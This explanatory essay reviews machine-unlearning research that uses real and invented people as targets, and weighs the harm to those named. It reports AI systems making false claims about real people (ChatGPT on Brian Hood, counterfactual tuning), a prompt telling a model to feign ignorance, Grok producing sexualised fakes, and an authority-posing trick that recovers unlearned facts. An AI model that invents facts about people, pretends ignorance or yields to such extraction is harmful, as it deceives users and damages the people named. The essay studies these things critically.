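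Pre-trained knowledge can be removed, at least in part, even though models forget it slowly. The best method on Qwen3-VL-8B was SCRUB, which trains a model to differ from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match the copy on everything else. It lowered accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about real targets from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on image questions about retained items fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. But when a question gave the target's name instead of a picture, the model still answered correctly 41.2% of the time.

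### What it costs to forget

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, their Proposition 1, for why removing pre-trained knowledge should be harder.

A researcher who has fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people can remove those facts by restoring the model's original parameters. The restored model was never trained on them, and it performs just as well on everything else as it did before fine-tuning.

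Pre-trained knowledge is already in θ₀, so the researcher has to move to new parameters, θ_u. Let s_target be the model's score on the knowledge it should forget and s_heldout its score on other knowledge. Forgetting succeeds when s_target falls to a chosen threshold τ. The cost, C, is the resulting fall in s_heldout, and the team proves a lower limit for it:

$$C\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\right)^{2}-\varepsilon_0\,\frac{\gamma}{K}$$

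The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- γ is how far the target score has to fall, or s_target(θ₀) − τ.
- K limits how quickly the target score can change. Moving the parameters a distance d changes it by at most Kd, so a fall of γ requires a move of at least γ/K.
- ε₀ limits how quickly the model could get better at other things as its parameters start to move. A move of d can add at most ε₀d to s_heldout.
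- μ sets the damage to other knowledge. A move of d takes at least μd²/2 off s_heldout, before counting any improvement.

A move of d therefore raises the loss by at least μd²/2 − ε₀d, and substituting the smallest possible move, γ/K, gives the formula. The team also requires ε₀ to be less than μγ/(2K), so the result is positive and a longer move can't lower it.

Suppose K and μ are both 1, the target score has to fall by 0.4, and ε₀ is 0.1. The parameters must then move at least 0.4, which does at least 0.4²/2, or 0.08, of damage. The improvement is at most 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, so the net damage is at least 0.04. Because damage grows with the square of the distance, the net damage rises quickly as forgetting becomes more thorough. If the target score had to fall by 0.8, the minimum net damage would be 0.24, six times as much. These numbers are only an illustration, since the team does not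 estimate the constants for a real model.

The team acknowledges that the assumption about μ is strong and that the result depends on it. The assumption requires every change to the parameters to damage other knowledge, apart from a small initial gain. In a model with billions of parameters, some changes might affect the target and almost nothing else, and then the minimum damage would no longer apply. The assumption expresses the idea that pre-trained knowledge is entangled with other knowledge, but the proof doesn't show that models are entangled in this way.

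Restoring θ₀ preserves what the model knew before fine-tuning, but it removes every invented person learned in the same fine-tuning, including those the model is supposed to keep. That would be a failure in TOFU. The proof also shows only that a solution preserving earlier knowledge exists, and unlearning methods may not find it. Gradient ascent didn't find it in the MLLMU-Bench tests, which is why the model did worse on the celebrity controls.

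The proof does not depend on whether the target is a person, or even real. The same formula would apply to a president, a cathedral or Sherlock Holmes, if the model learned about them in pre-training.

### How large the gap is

An earlier experiment found a much larger gap. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-1.5-13B facts about 100 of MLLMU-Bench's invented people and then had it forget 50 of them. They also had the model forget 20 real celebrities it already knew well. They tried gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and negative preference optimization. Forgetting the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while forgetting the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

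The celebrities came from MLLMU-Bench's controls. One team had included them only to check for side effects, and a year later another team used them as targets. Researchers who publish data about real people can't guarantee that later users will keep those people in the same role.

The 90% figure needs some caution because Kawakami and colleagues state that they used LoRA to make the model forget invented people, but do not say whether they used it for the celebrities. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, which tends to limit damage. If they updated the model's own parameters for the celebrities instead, that could account for some of the collapse. In another of their experiments, the choice of which parameters to update made a large difference. Gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated the language model together with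 the component that connects it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it updated the language model alone. Chew and colleagues used LoRA for both real and invented targets, which makes their comparison fairer, though they warn that updating the whole model might give different results.

A demanding enough test on invented people can also reveal a collapse. Kawakami and colleagues split the 50 invented people into five groups and had the model forget one group after another. By the end, it had lost almost all its general ability, whereas forgetting all 50 at once did far less damage. A company would receive erasure requests over months or years, so forgetting in stages is a more realistic test than a single large deletion, and it needs no real targets.

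Results for text models are more mixed. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) tests unlearning in two models on 30 real people, one at a time, and on invented authors from TOFU. It compares gradient ascent with its own method, in which the model generates short facts and longer descriptions of the target and is then trained to make that text less likely.

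In every row of the table, the model no longer gave any of the tested facts about the target. The middle columns show the share of facts it previously knew about other people in the same set that it still got right. The last two columns show how many points its average score on seven general tests fell.

| Model and method | Facts kept, real people | Facts kept, invented people | General ability lost, real targets | General ability lost, invented targets |
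|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 12.4% | 67.9% | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 20.6% | 4.1% | 14.6 | 9.0 |
| Mistral-7B, new method | 84.0% | 69.4% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, new method | 70.3% | 61.1% | 2.5 | 0.3 |

With gradient ascent on Mistral, forgetting a real person did far more damage than forgetting an invented one, as in the other studies. On Llama, gradient ascent also reduced general ability more for real targets, but the model retained facts about other people better in the real set. The new method reduced general ability only slightly for both real and invented targets, and both models retained more facts in the real set. Much of the damage in the earlier studies may therefore come from crude methods, and the gap between real and invented targets could shrink as methods improve.

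Tests on invented people can also mislead for reasons unrelated to pre-training. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on up to 500 of the questions, and its accuracy rose on questions about other authors it had never encountered. Since studying one person's biography can't teach a model another's, the questions must share patterns that help it guess. Feng and colleagues attribute these patterns to TOFU, though their multiple-choice version may have added some. Either way, a model might seem to remember an author when it is only guessing well.

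Success at removing invented people added by fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on celebrities. In the experiments, unlearning damages a model's general ability more when the targets are real people it learned about in pretraining, but the size of the difference varies widely. The experiments also don't show that the targets have to be real people.

### Teaching invented people from the start

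A model can learn about invented people in pre-training if researchers include text about them in the data. This requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive, but two teams have done it.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Some biographies appeared ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to forget details such as a person's employer, using questions and answers about those details.

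After the team used gradient ascent to make the smallest model forget people's employers, its accuracy on questions about them fell below 20% for both common and rare biographies. But when the team gave it the start of a biography to continue, it still filled in the employer about 20 percentage points more often for common biographies than for rare ones. Larger models showed a wider gap between the two tests because they stopped answering the questions but could still complete more of the biographies. The models therefore kept the same kind of hidden knowledge about invented people that makes unlearning a celebrity difficult.

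This seems to conflict with the finding by Shah and colleagues that gradient ascent affects well-connected facts most, but the two teams measured different things. A fact can appear many times in the same few sentences without being connected to many other facts. The direct questions in the experiment on biographies did not reveal the difference either.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test with real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often a country appeared near its capital, or a book near its author, and compared common pairs with pairs at least 100 times rarer. The common facts were again harder to remove. Facts about a famous person may therefore be hard to remove largely because the training data repeats them. Researchers can study the effect of repetition with capital cities.

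The same result matters for the private people whom unlearning is meant to protect. A model that can reproduce a private person's address probably learned it in pre-training, from very few pages. Models also learn about celebrities in pre-training, but from many pages, and they learn about TOFU's fictional writers in brief fine-tuning instead. An invented person who appears a few times in the pre-training data resembles a private person in both respects.

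*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides such people in larger models. The team trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages, including biographies that a program generated from a template. One biography describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. The team inserted each biography between 0 and 256 times, at random, so that researchers could study how repetition affects what a model memorises.

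Researchers can therefore compare each model with a closely matched one that was not trained on the biographies, and they can control how well a model learns about a person. After 16 repetitions, an 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name.

Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation depended on when they inserted the passages. The finished model had not memorised passages inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Fine-tuned knowledge is always learned last, which is another reason to doubt that it behaves like most of what a model learns.

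Such models still leave out much of what makes a celebrity difficult to unlearn. Nobody has reviewed Dora Sloan's dives, interviewed her coach or mentioned her in a rival's obituary. Repeating one biography won't reproduce these connections, which may make forgetting harder. Researchers could have a language model write the reviews and interviews too, which would cost little compared with the training. Scale is a harder limit to overcome. The largest training set in *Hubble* has 500 billion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3, and outsiders can't insert Dora Sloan into an existing commercial chatbot.

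*Hubble* also uses data about real people. Wei and colleagues added cases from the European Court of Human Rights to the models' training data. These cases include personal details of those involved, few of whom are likely to be famous. The choice is surprising because the team also writes that people still have expectations of privacy when their public information is reused to train a model. The court cases are more naturally written than text made from a template, but a language model could have written invented cases.

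### Fruit, fiction and the dead

Researchers who can't afford to train a new model still need something that existing models learned in pre-training. It doesn't have to be a living person or, for many purposes, a person at all.

In GEMMU, comparing real with invented landmarks revealed the same contrast between pre-trained and fine-tuned knowledge as comparing real with invented people. Chew and colleagues also showed how much settings matter by using fruit, with no need for celebrities. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reply that it did not know about certain fruits, three of four learning rates had essentially no effect after eight epochs, and only the highest worked.

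The main rankings in GEMMU average over people, landmarks, car brands and fruit, so they can't show whether people are harder to forget than the other categories. Separate rankings for each category would help to settle this. If the nine methods ranked in the same order for landmarks as for people, future teams could leave people out of most comparisons. If the order changed, that would be a reason to keep people in, and critics of celebrity benchmarks would have to take it seriously.

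People differ from fruit in ways that could matter. A biography connects its subject to relatives, colleagues, employers and places, and a good method has to remove some of those connections without damaging what the model knows about the others. Fictional characters can have similar connections. Harry Potter has parents, friends, enemies and a school, and, as with a real person, it is unclear how much related material a model should forget when it unlearns him. Qiu and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets the novels should also forget material about them on fan wikis and blogs. The equivalent question for a politician is whether to remove only her speeches or also newspaper coverage of them.

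Shah and colleagues tested this substitution by comparing Harry Potter with US senators. For every model and both unlearning methods, the relation between how well connected a fact was and whether it survived had the same direction for the senators as for Harry Potter. A researcher who had used only Harry Potter would have reached the right conclusion about senators on that point.

The team tried to recover forgotten facts by having the user claim some authority, for instance by posing as a Hogwarts records official. After unlearning with the method that substitutes generic continuations, this trick raised recall of Harry Potter facts by a smaller proportion in larger models (a correlation of −0.92 with model size), but raised recall of facts about senators by a larger proportion (+0.87). Someone who had tested only the novels might have wrongly concluded that large models resist this trick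 better. The contrast may not hold up, because each correlation rests on just four models and the method's inventors had developed it on Harry Potter. It is still a good reason to check a fictional substitute against something real before relying on it.

Fiction works less well with images. Most photographs of Harry Potter show the actor Daniel Radcliffe, so a test that used them would still involve a living celebrity. Cartoon characters avoid that problem, but a model may recognise a drawing differently from a human face.

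People who died long ago are closer substitutes for living celebrities than invented people are, and they could serve as targets as well as controls. Much has been written about Abraham Lincoln, including his family, illnesses and political enemies. Researchers could test whether a model can forget his mother's name but still remember that he was president. They could also test whether removing him damages the model's knowledge of his generals and cabinet, who would form the retain set. His photographs are less useful because there are few of them, all in black and white, while a model may have been trained on thousands of colour pictures of a film star at different ages. There are more pictures of people who died more recently, but those people also have more living relatives.

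Much less research needs living people than current benchmarks suggest. Developers often train chatbots to be more careful with living people's personal details, and a test on a dead figure such as Lincoln might not show how unlearning interacts with that training. A company that receives an erasure request also has to check whether its own model has forgotten that particular person, which a test on someone else can't show. But that person has asked for the erasure, unlike people chosen from a ranking by fame.

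The best remaining reason to use living celebrities is to test whether a multimodal model can stop recognising a face it learned from many modern photographs. Researchers need someone with many such photographs online, which usually means someone famous. The test requires the person's face and name, and perhaps the job that made them famous, but not their mother's maiden name or medical history.

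## Does the research harm or help the people it names?

A model's wrong answers hardly affect a celebrity while they stay in the laboratory. An experiment can harm or help her only through a released model, a released dataset or the paper itself. If a company puts the altered model into a chatbot, users may read false statements about her. A dataset lets strangers reuse photographs of her and facts about her for purposes the researchers never considered. A paper may print questions about her life or false answers to them, though readers will usually know why the paper includes them.

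Three harms seem possible. A model may generate false claims about the people it was supposed to forget, researchers may spread rumours by using them as test material, and someone may rely on a removal that leaves facts in the model. The clearest possible benefit is protection from fake pictures. The teams that run these experiments report no case of harm to the people named in them, but they don't describe contacting those people or tracking what others did with the data. Most of the evidence is about how models behave in tests.

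### Invented facts about real people

Gradient ascent makes the correct answer less likely without supplying another, so a model may give a false one instead. False statements from a chatbot can harm people, as they did when ChatGPT falsely said Brian Hood was guilty of bribery. It is harder to establish how much unlearning adds to this problem, because most tests do not distinguish false answers from refusals.

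*Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used refusals to protect real people. The team built and released RETURN, a dataset of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages, and had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. LLaMA-3-8B answered at least 80% of the questions correctly for 466 of these people. The team put about a tenth of the 466 in the forget set and the rest in the retain set.

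Their name-aware method trains the model to refuse questions about a target by name, as in "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Darrell Hammond." To create more training examples, the team took questions about other people, such as the nationality of Robert Burns, and swapped in Hammond's name. Including the name in the refusal is meant to teach the model whom to refuse. A model trained to reply "I don't know" lacks this cue and tends to give that reply about other people too.

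When training also penalized differences from the original model on the retain set, the name-aware method cut accuracy by 93.7% on questions about the targets and by 32.2% on questions about everyone else. With the same penalty, the "I don't know" method cut accuracy by 96.2% and 48.0%, respectively. Without any protection for the retain set, the name-aware model answered almost no questions about anyone correctly.

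Liu, Zhu and colleagues mark an answer as wrong when it contradicts the reference answer, so a false birthplace improves a method's forget score. None of these figures measures how often a model invents facts. Training a model to refuse should make it less likely to invent them, but the scores can't confirm that.

A refusal by name also has drawbacks. The user can infer that someone wanted the information removed, and the refusal would presumably apply to every other Darrell Hammond, as ChatGPT's block applied to every David Mayer.

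*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) did count invented facts, but only about TOFU's fictional authors. Its method reduces the model's attention to the words that carry a fact. The researchers had GPT-4 judge whether each answer revealed the forgotten fact or gave a plausible but false one. GPT-4 found neither in the main test, but when the researchers reworded the questions or added noise to them, 5% to 7% of answers contained invented facts.

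The usual measure of forgetting can give a higher score to a method that makes a model invent facts. In one example, Evelyn Desmet is a fictional author born in Brussels. After unlearning with the method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, the model answered that she was born in London. After unlearning with the newer method, it answered "Nobody knows." The older method scored 0.89 on TOFU's measure of forgetting and the newer one 0.17. TOFU compares the model with one never trained on the author, which would often guess too, so a confident false birthplace can look like good forgetting. The false answer does Desmet no harm because she is not real, but a company that used this score to choose a method for real people might choose one that makes things up about them. The newer method could also produce false answers about real people, since "Nobody knows" would be wrong for a novelist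 whose birthplace is on Wikipedia.

### False biographies as a method

Some unlearning methods deliberately train a model to give an invented answer in place of the true one, so that Stephen King's birthplace might become Beijing. This is called counterfactual tuning. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on RWKU's public figures. One of them, AltPO, lowered LLaMA3's accuracy on questions about the targets from 92.3% to 28.1%. Many of the wrong answers were presumably invented facts, since the method trains the model to produce them, but the researchers did not count how many.

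Ye and colleagues instead measured how often the models made things up on unrelated questions, using a general test called HaluEval. The table shows the share of items each model failed before and after unlearning.

| Method | LLaMA3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.2% | 18.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 34.3% | 22.8% |
| Negative preference optimization | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| Counterfactual tuning, basic version | 61.8% | 29.4% |
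| Counterfactual tuning, preferring false biographies to true ones | 55.1% | 66.5% |
| Counterfactual tuning, AltPO | 54.6% | 43.4% |

All three counterfactual methods raised the failure rate more than gradient ascent did, and on LLaMA3 they roughly doubled it. Two refusal-training methods lowered the rate on LLaMA3 but raised it on Mistral. The team suspects that the improvement on LLaMA3 came from the model refusing too often, which the test rewards. The results suggest that teaching a model falsehoods about King makes it less reliable on unrelated subjects, which may include other people. They don't measure how often a model makes false claims about King himself.

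The obvious repair, making the false biography consistent, would be worse for King because a consistent biography is more believable than a contradictory one. Ye and colleagues found that carelessly invented biographies contradict one another, with one text placing his birth in Beijing and another in Tokyo, and that these contradictions weaken the unlearning. So they had a language model invent a consistent false profile for each target, with details such as birth date, education and family, and write 500 passages that agreed with it. In training with the basic version of counterfactual tuning, this lowered LLaMA3's score on the targets from 48.8% to 37.6% and barely changed its score on retained knowledge.

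In their impact statement, Ye and colleagues write that their training and evaluation data consist solely of public facts about well-known people, but the counterfactual passages are false by design. Publishing such passages in a dataset also carries a risk. RWKU supplies training material for several kinds of method, including counterfactual ones, and developers who collect text from the web could train a later model on a false biography without knowing its purpose. There is no evidence that this has happened, and a few hundred false passages about King would be far outnumbered by accurate ones. They could have a greater effect on what a model learns about someone with little written about them.

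Researchers can avoid false biographies by having a model claim not to know a person. In one comparison, *Cortex* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to "Feign Complete Ignorance" of ten people from RWKU, including Paris Hilton, Prince Harry and Confucius. The model should reply that it doesn't know them and leave them out of answers on broader subjects. This avoids inventing a biography, but it still misleads the user about what the model knows. The model would not mislead anyone if it said openly that it was refusing to answer.

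### Rumours about footballers

RWKU's false biographies are a by-product of one kind of method, but in *OFFSIDE* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2026), doubtful claims about real people are what the model is meant to forget. The paper tests whether a multimodal model can forget misinformation, using transfer rumours about 80 real players from the 20 English Premier League clubs.

The team looked at nearly 200 players to find 80 with enough rumours and pictures. They took the rumours from the football website Transfermarkt and the pictures from Google, after the summer 2025 transfer window had closed. Each player has eight pictures. One contains a transfer rumour and belongs to the forget set, and another corrects the rumour. Three show the player's time at different clubs and belong to the retain set, and the other three are altered copies of these, used for testing. Every picture has 14 questions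 and answers. Six are about what the team calls private information, such as a transfer fee or market value, and eight are about facts such as height and date of birth. Two football experts checked everything twice.

The team fine-tunes a model on the rumours and the retain set, applies an unlearning method, and then trains the model on the corrected facts. GPT-4o rates how well the model's answers agree with the reference answers, out of 10. On the rumour pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.67 before fine-tuning and 9.86 after it. The best unlearning method lowered the score to 0.57, but it rose to 4.55 after the model was trained on the corrected facts.

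Zheng and colleagues conclude that the methods hide the rumours instead of removing them. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because eight of the 14 questions about each rumour picture concern true facts, such as the player's height, which the model relearns from the corrected pictures. Part of the recovery may therefore have nothing to do with the rumour. The team also checked every rumour visible in a picture and found that no method had removed any of them. The model could read the false claim from the picture again.

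The team reports no harm to the players. A model that has learned the rumours could mislead fans if someone released it, but Transfermarkt already publishes such rumours to a far larger audience, and footballers' market values are public. The dataset is a greater concern than the model because it attaches doubtful claims to the names and faces of 80 real people, even though most of its 15,680 records are not rumours. The team acknowledges that malicious users could use it to spread misinformation, and that rumours presented as images may also infringe players' image rights. The paper describes the data in detail and prints examples, but gives no download address.

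The paper could cause more trouble as a model for other research. *OFFSIDE* warns that making up visual rumours could violate people's privacy, reputation and image rights, and gives this as one reason for collecting existing rumours instead. Elsewhere in the appendix, however, it suggests extending the design to other fields by adding false text or icons to pictures of singers and politicians. A fabricated picture of a politician could do much more damage than a false transfer story, which is soon forgotten. Researchers could run the same test with an invented politician.

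### Removal that doesn't last

Two 2026 papers found that facts a model has supposedly forgotten can often be recovered: *PrivUn*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, and *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, by Hu, Tian and colleagues.

Failed unlearning matters little to a film star whose details are on Wikipedia, but it could seriously harm a private person. If a company wrongly tells her that it has removed her address from its chatbot, she may take no further precautions. Research that exposes the failure helps her if companies read it.

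Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 invented people, with years of birth, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers, partly to avoid the ethical risks of real data. Chen and colleagues used personal details from the emails of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company. A US regulator had made about 500,000 of these emails public. Most of the employees were never famous, so they have a better complaint than the celebrities in RWKU, but they get less attention in arguments about public figures.

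### Erasing a face from an image generator

So far, the people named in this research have had little to gain from it. Few novelists want a chatbot to forget their books, but almost everyone would want an image generator to stop producing fake pictures of them. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that in January 2026 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, could make sexualised pictures of real people from ordinary photographs. The victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and the pictures spread rapidly on X.

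Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested whether unlearning can stop a model from drawing particular people. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, and 33 targets: ten celebrities and a mix of artistic styles, protected characters and kinds of offensive content. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each target. For the celebrities, recognition software with 98% accuracy checked whether the person appeared in the resulting images.

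The original model produced a recognisable celebrity in 62.8% of its pictures, averaged over the ten celebrities. All seven unlearning methods brought this below 10%, and six brought it below 3%. The table also shows two measures of side effects. The first is whether the model could still draw the 100 dictionary terms most closely associated with each target. The second is whether its pictures still contained the other things mentioned in a prompt, such as a car or a hat.

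| Method | Celebrity recognisable | Related concepts still drawn | Rest of the prompt drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8% | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| SLD | 1.2% | 37.8% | 57.6% |
| AC | 2.2% | 42.9% | 58.7% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 20.4% | 53.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.1% | 57.6% |
| SA | 0.2% | 9.9% | 48.2% |
| RECELER | 0.8% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 24.1% | 54.4% |

UCE, which recalculates some of the parameters that connect words to pictures, did best overall on celebrities. It took less than a minute, and the model could still draw about three quarters of the related concepts it could draw before. SA took 476 hours of computing, and the model could still draw about a fifth of them. The differences between the lowest celebrity rates mean little because they are smaller than the recognition software's error rate.

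Every method damaged related concepts to some extent. For example, after the team removed the yellow cartoon character Pikachu, some of the models could no longer draw a banana. The averages for celebrities do not show whether the lost concepts included other people, so erasing one actor might make a model worse at drawing another.

Protection can also depend on the prompt's language. After unlearning with AC, which trains the model to replace the target with something else, the celebrity appeared in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts but 12.8% from prompts translated into five other European languages. That is still far below the original model's 68.6%, but a celebrity with fans across Europe would want a company to test prompts in other languages.

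Celebrities are much easier to erase than other targets. On average, the same methods left artistic styles recognisable in 3.8% to 41.3% of pictures, and offensive content in 27.2% to 60.3%. An actor who wants no pictures of herself at all could therefore expect better results than a company trying to remove nudity or violence from a model.

The Grok scandal also shows the limits of this protection. Moon and colleagues tested whether a model could draw a celebrity from a text prompt, but Grok's users supplied photographs. A model that has unlearned an actor's face can still alter an uploaded picture of her. Erasure also does not change older versions of a model that people have already downloaded. It is most useful against casual misuse of a service that a company controls, where someone types a famous name and gets a convincing fake.

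The research requires making fake pictures. If Moon and colleagues made one picture per prompt, the original model alone produced about 6,300 recognisable fakes of each celebrity. The prompts for offensive content were a separate category. The team says the release of its code and dataset is meant to help others improve the methods. Making ordinary pictures for software to check, and keeping them in the laboratory, seems a small intrusion compared with the abuse the methods could prevent.

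### Who takes the risk and who gains

In research on image generators, the people named are among those who could benefit. Famous people are the easiest to fake from a name alone because models are trained on so many pictures of them, and an unlearning method that works on ten celebrities would probably help others. The people named benefit only if companies adopt the method, but they have a plausible interest in its success.

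Text benchmarks divide the risks and benefits differently. They name famous people, but the people most likely to benefit are private individuals who want an address or a medical detail removed from a model. The risk to those named is usually small, which makes the research easier to defend, but they bear it for other people's benefit and did not agree to it.

In text models, unlearning offers famous people one direct benefit. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey of the field, cites earlier work showing that removing false information from a model can reduce how often it produces made-up claims. Someone in Hood's position might want this. The survey adds that editing is a better choice when the aim is to replace a false statement with a true one, as Max Schrems wanted for his date of birth.

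The risk also grows when researchers include less famous people. RWKU covers only 200 household names, but RETURN covers more than ten times as many people, including film producers such as Ceán Chaffin, whom most filmgoers could not name. A false statement about a producer may be harder to check and easier to believe than one about Stephen King, and a released dataset makes up a larger share of what strangers can find about the producer.

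People whom the model is supposed to remember face the side effects of unlearning but don't benefit from it. In RETURN, these are the other nine tenths of the 466 people, and the name-aware model lost nearly a third of its accuracy about them. Accuracy about MLLMU-Bench's celebrity controls fell similarly under gradient ascent.

Relatives are in the weakest position because they lack the celebrity's fame and ability to correct the record in public. When researchers invent a new father for Stephen King, they also write something false about his real father. Ye and colleagues mention altered fathers and grandfathers only as a source of inconsistency in the training data, not as people affected by the false statements.

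Relatives also cannot count on being protected when someone else's details are removed. Chen and colleagues examined which other details a model lost when it unlearned those of some Enron employees. The losses barely correlated with who had emailed whom (−0.04), but correlated strongly with whether two details pushed the model's parameters in similar directions during training (0.73). If the same holds for families, a company that removes Mara Velling from its model might leave her brother Jonas's details intact or erase them too, and neither sibling could tell in advance which would happen.

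## Who can decide what a famous person would want forgotten?

Mara Velling could list the facts she would like a model to forget if anyone asked her. Nobody is known to have asked the 500 real people in PPU-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, which used answers from three AI models instead.

Guang and colleagues reasonably argue that people rarely want a model to forget everything about them, and that most would ask it to forget only a few facts. RWKU doesn't cover this, because it tests the removal of everything about a person. But to test partial removal on real people, researchers have to decide which facts about each person the model should forget.

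### Sorting 500 lives

The team gave each person's Wikipedia article to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it write a three-part profile. Basic information covers identity and background, such as name, birth, education and family. Normal information covers public achievements, such as works and awards. Sensitive information covers health, trauma, controversies, legal trouble and anything else the person might not want others to spread. The team then checked the profiles against Wikipedia by hand and removed unsupported facts.

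The prompts directed the model to look for sensitive facts. One called for as rich a profile as possible, including any health problems, legal issues, political views and major accidents that the article described. The next required at least 50 questions per person, with at least 12 from each category, so even someone with an uneventful article was supposed to get a dozen sensitive questions. After the team removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could not answer well, about 24 per person remained.

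The categories don't always match what people would want to protect. Relatives' names count as basic information, so when the researchers have a model forget only the sensitive facts, it is supposed to keep naming someone's children. The sample profile lists political endorsements as sensitive, although many people make endorsements so that others will hear of them. The manual check evidently missed some problems, such as a health entry in the same profile that describes a matter after stating that the source does not specifically mention it.

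Each question has a label with the person's name and the category, and the team has put the data online. Wikipedia already publishes most of the facts, but it doesn't sort them by how much they might hurt the person.

### Speaking as Jimi Hendrix

The researchers also made a personalised version of the test, with a separate list of facts to forget for each person. To draw up the lists, they gave a biography and a set of questions to GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model to simulate a deletion request in the first person and give a short reason for every choice. A fact went on the list if at least two of the three models chose it. The researchers then ran automatic checks and read the reasons.

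The printed example is the guitarist Jimi Hendrix, who died in 1970. Out of 24 items, GPT-5.4-mini chose 9 for deletion, Gemini 7 and Claude 6. Each model summarized its deletion request in Hendrix's voice. All three requests kept the music and removed painful or embarrassing parts of his private life.

That agreement is weak evidence about Hendrix, because the prompt called for most of it. The instructions to pick "a moderate subset" and not to delete everything help to explain why the three counts are close. Another instruction was to "usually keep most core career-related and identity-defining facts", so a model that followed it would keep the music regardless of how it assessed Hendrix. The majority vote doesn't filter out much either. If the models had picked 9, 7 and 6 items at random, at least two would still have agreed on about five.

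A request written this way could easily lead a model to misjudge what Velling would want forgotten. She told a magazine about her cancer because she wanted readers to get tested, but a model that had only her Wikipedia article would probably mark the illness for deletion. She might instead want the models to forget a film she is ashamed of, which the prompt steers them towards keeping as part of her career.

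The problem with Karsten, the invented minister who gave a road contract to her husband's company, is that a model might correctly predict that she would want the contract forgotten. PPU-Bench includes politicians, and the prompt contains no instruction for the models to consider whether voters need a fact. One of the summaries for Hendrix includes a request to remove circumstances that cast him in a negative light. Granting that request does little damage for a guitarist who died more than 50 years ago, but a minister's request on the same grounds should often be refused.

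Guang and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness in their limitations section, where they write that simulated requests "cannot fully replace real users' subjective preferences" and suggest future user studies. Elsewhere they call the personalised test more realistic and user-centric than earlier ones. It is more realistic in form, since some facts about a person are removed and others are kept, but there is no evidence that the lists resemble the ones these people would write.

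### What the methods removed

Guang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two multimodal models. The table shows how gradient difference, which they call GA_diff, changed Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Image questions show the person's photograph, and text questions give the name. Each question has four options, one of which is "I don't know" or "None of the above", so random guessing would score 25%.

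| Test | To forget, image | To forget, text | To keep, image | To keep, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (all facts about 30% of the people) | 60.44% → 13.98% | 59.97% → 62.28% | 62.11% → 62.68% | 62.33% → 64.64% |
| Selective (sensitive facts only) | 65.31% → 34.80% | 60.20% → 31.20% | 59.85% → 64.39% | 62.29% → 65.41% |
| Personalised (simulated requests) | 62.48% → 58.86% | 57.45% → 52.72% | 61.19% → 64.79% | 63.07% → 65.46% |
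| Personalised, with the team's addition | 62.48% → 23.48% | 57.45% → 32.28% | 61.19% → 60.57% | 63.07% → 62.81% |

In the complete test, the model mostly stopped answering questions about a photograph but did as well as before when the question gave the name. Guang and colleagues conclude that the method had mainly broken the link between the face and the facts. Chew and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method, RMU.

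When the model had to forget only the sensitive facts, both kinds of score fell by roughly half. The simulated requests were much harder, and gradient difference barely affected the facts on the lists. So the team added a third term to the loss, which compares facts about the same person:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;m-(\ell_f-\ell_r)\bigr)$$

Here ℓ_f is the model's average loss per token on an answer it should forget, ℓ_r is the same for an answer it should keep, and m is a margin, set to 1.5. The penalty reaches zero once ℓ_f exceeds ℓ_r by the margin. At that point, the model gives a typical token of the forgotten answer less than a quarter of the probability it gives a typical token of the kept one. With this term, accuracy on the facts to forget fell close to chance, and accuracy on the facts to keep hardly changed.

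If developers can remove chosen facts from a biography and leave the rest alone, who chooses those facts becomes a practical question. But what Hendrix would have wanted hardly matters to the experiment. The personalised test is probably hard because each list cuts across the categories within one person's life, and a random list would do that too. Guang and colleagues do not report a comparison with random lists. If random lists ranked the methods in the same order, the simulated requests would add nothing to the science, and releasing them would still make public a guess at what 500 people would most like to hide.

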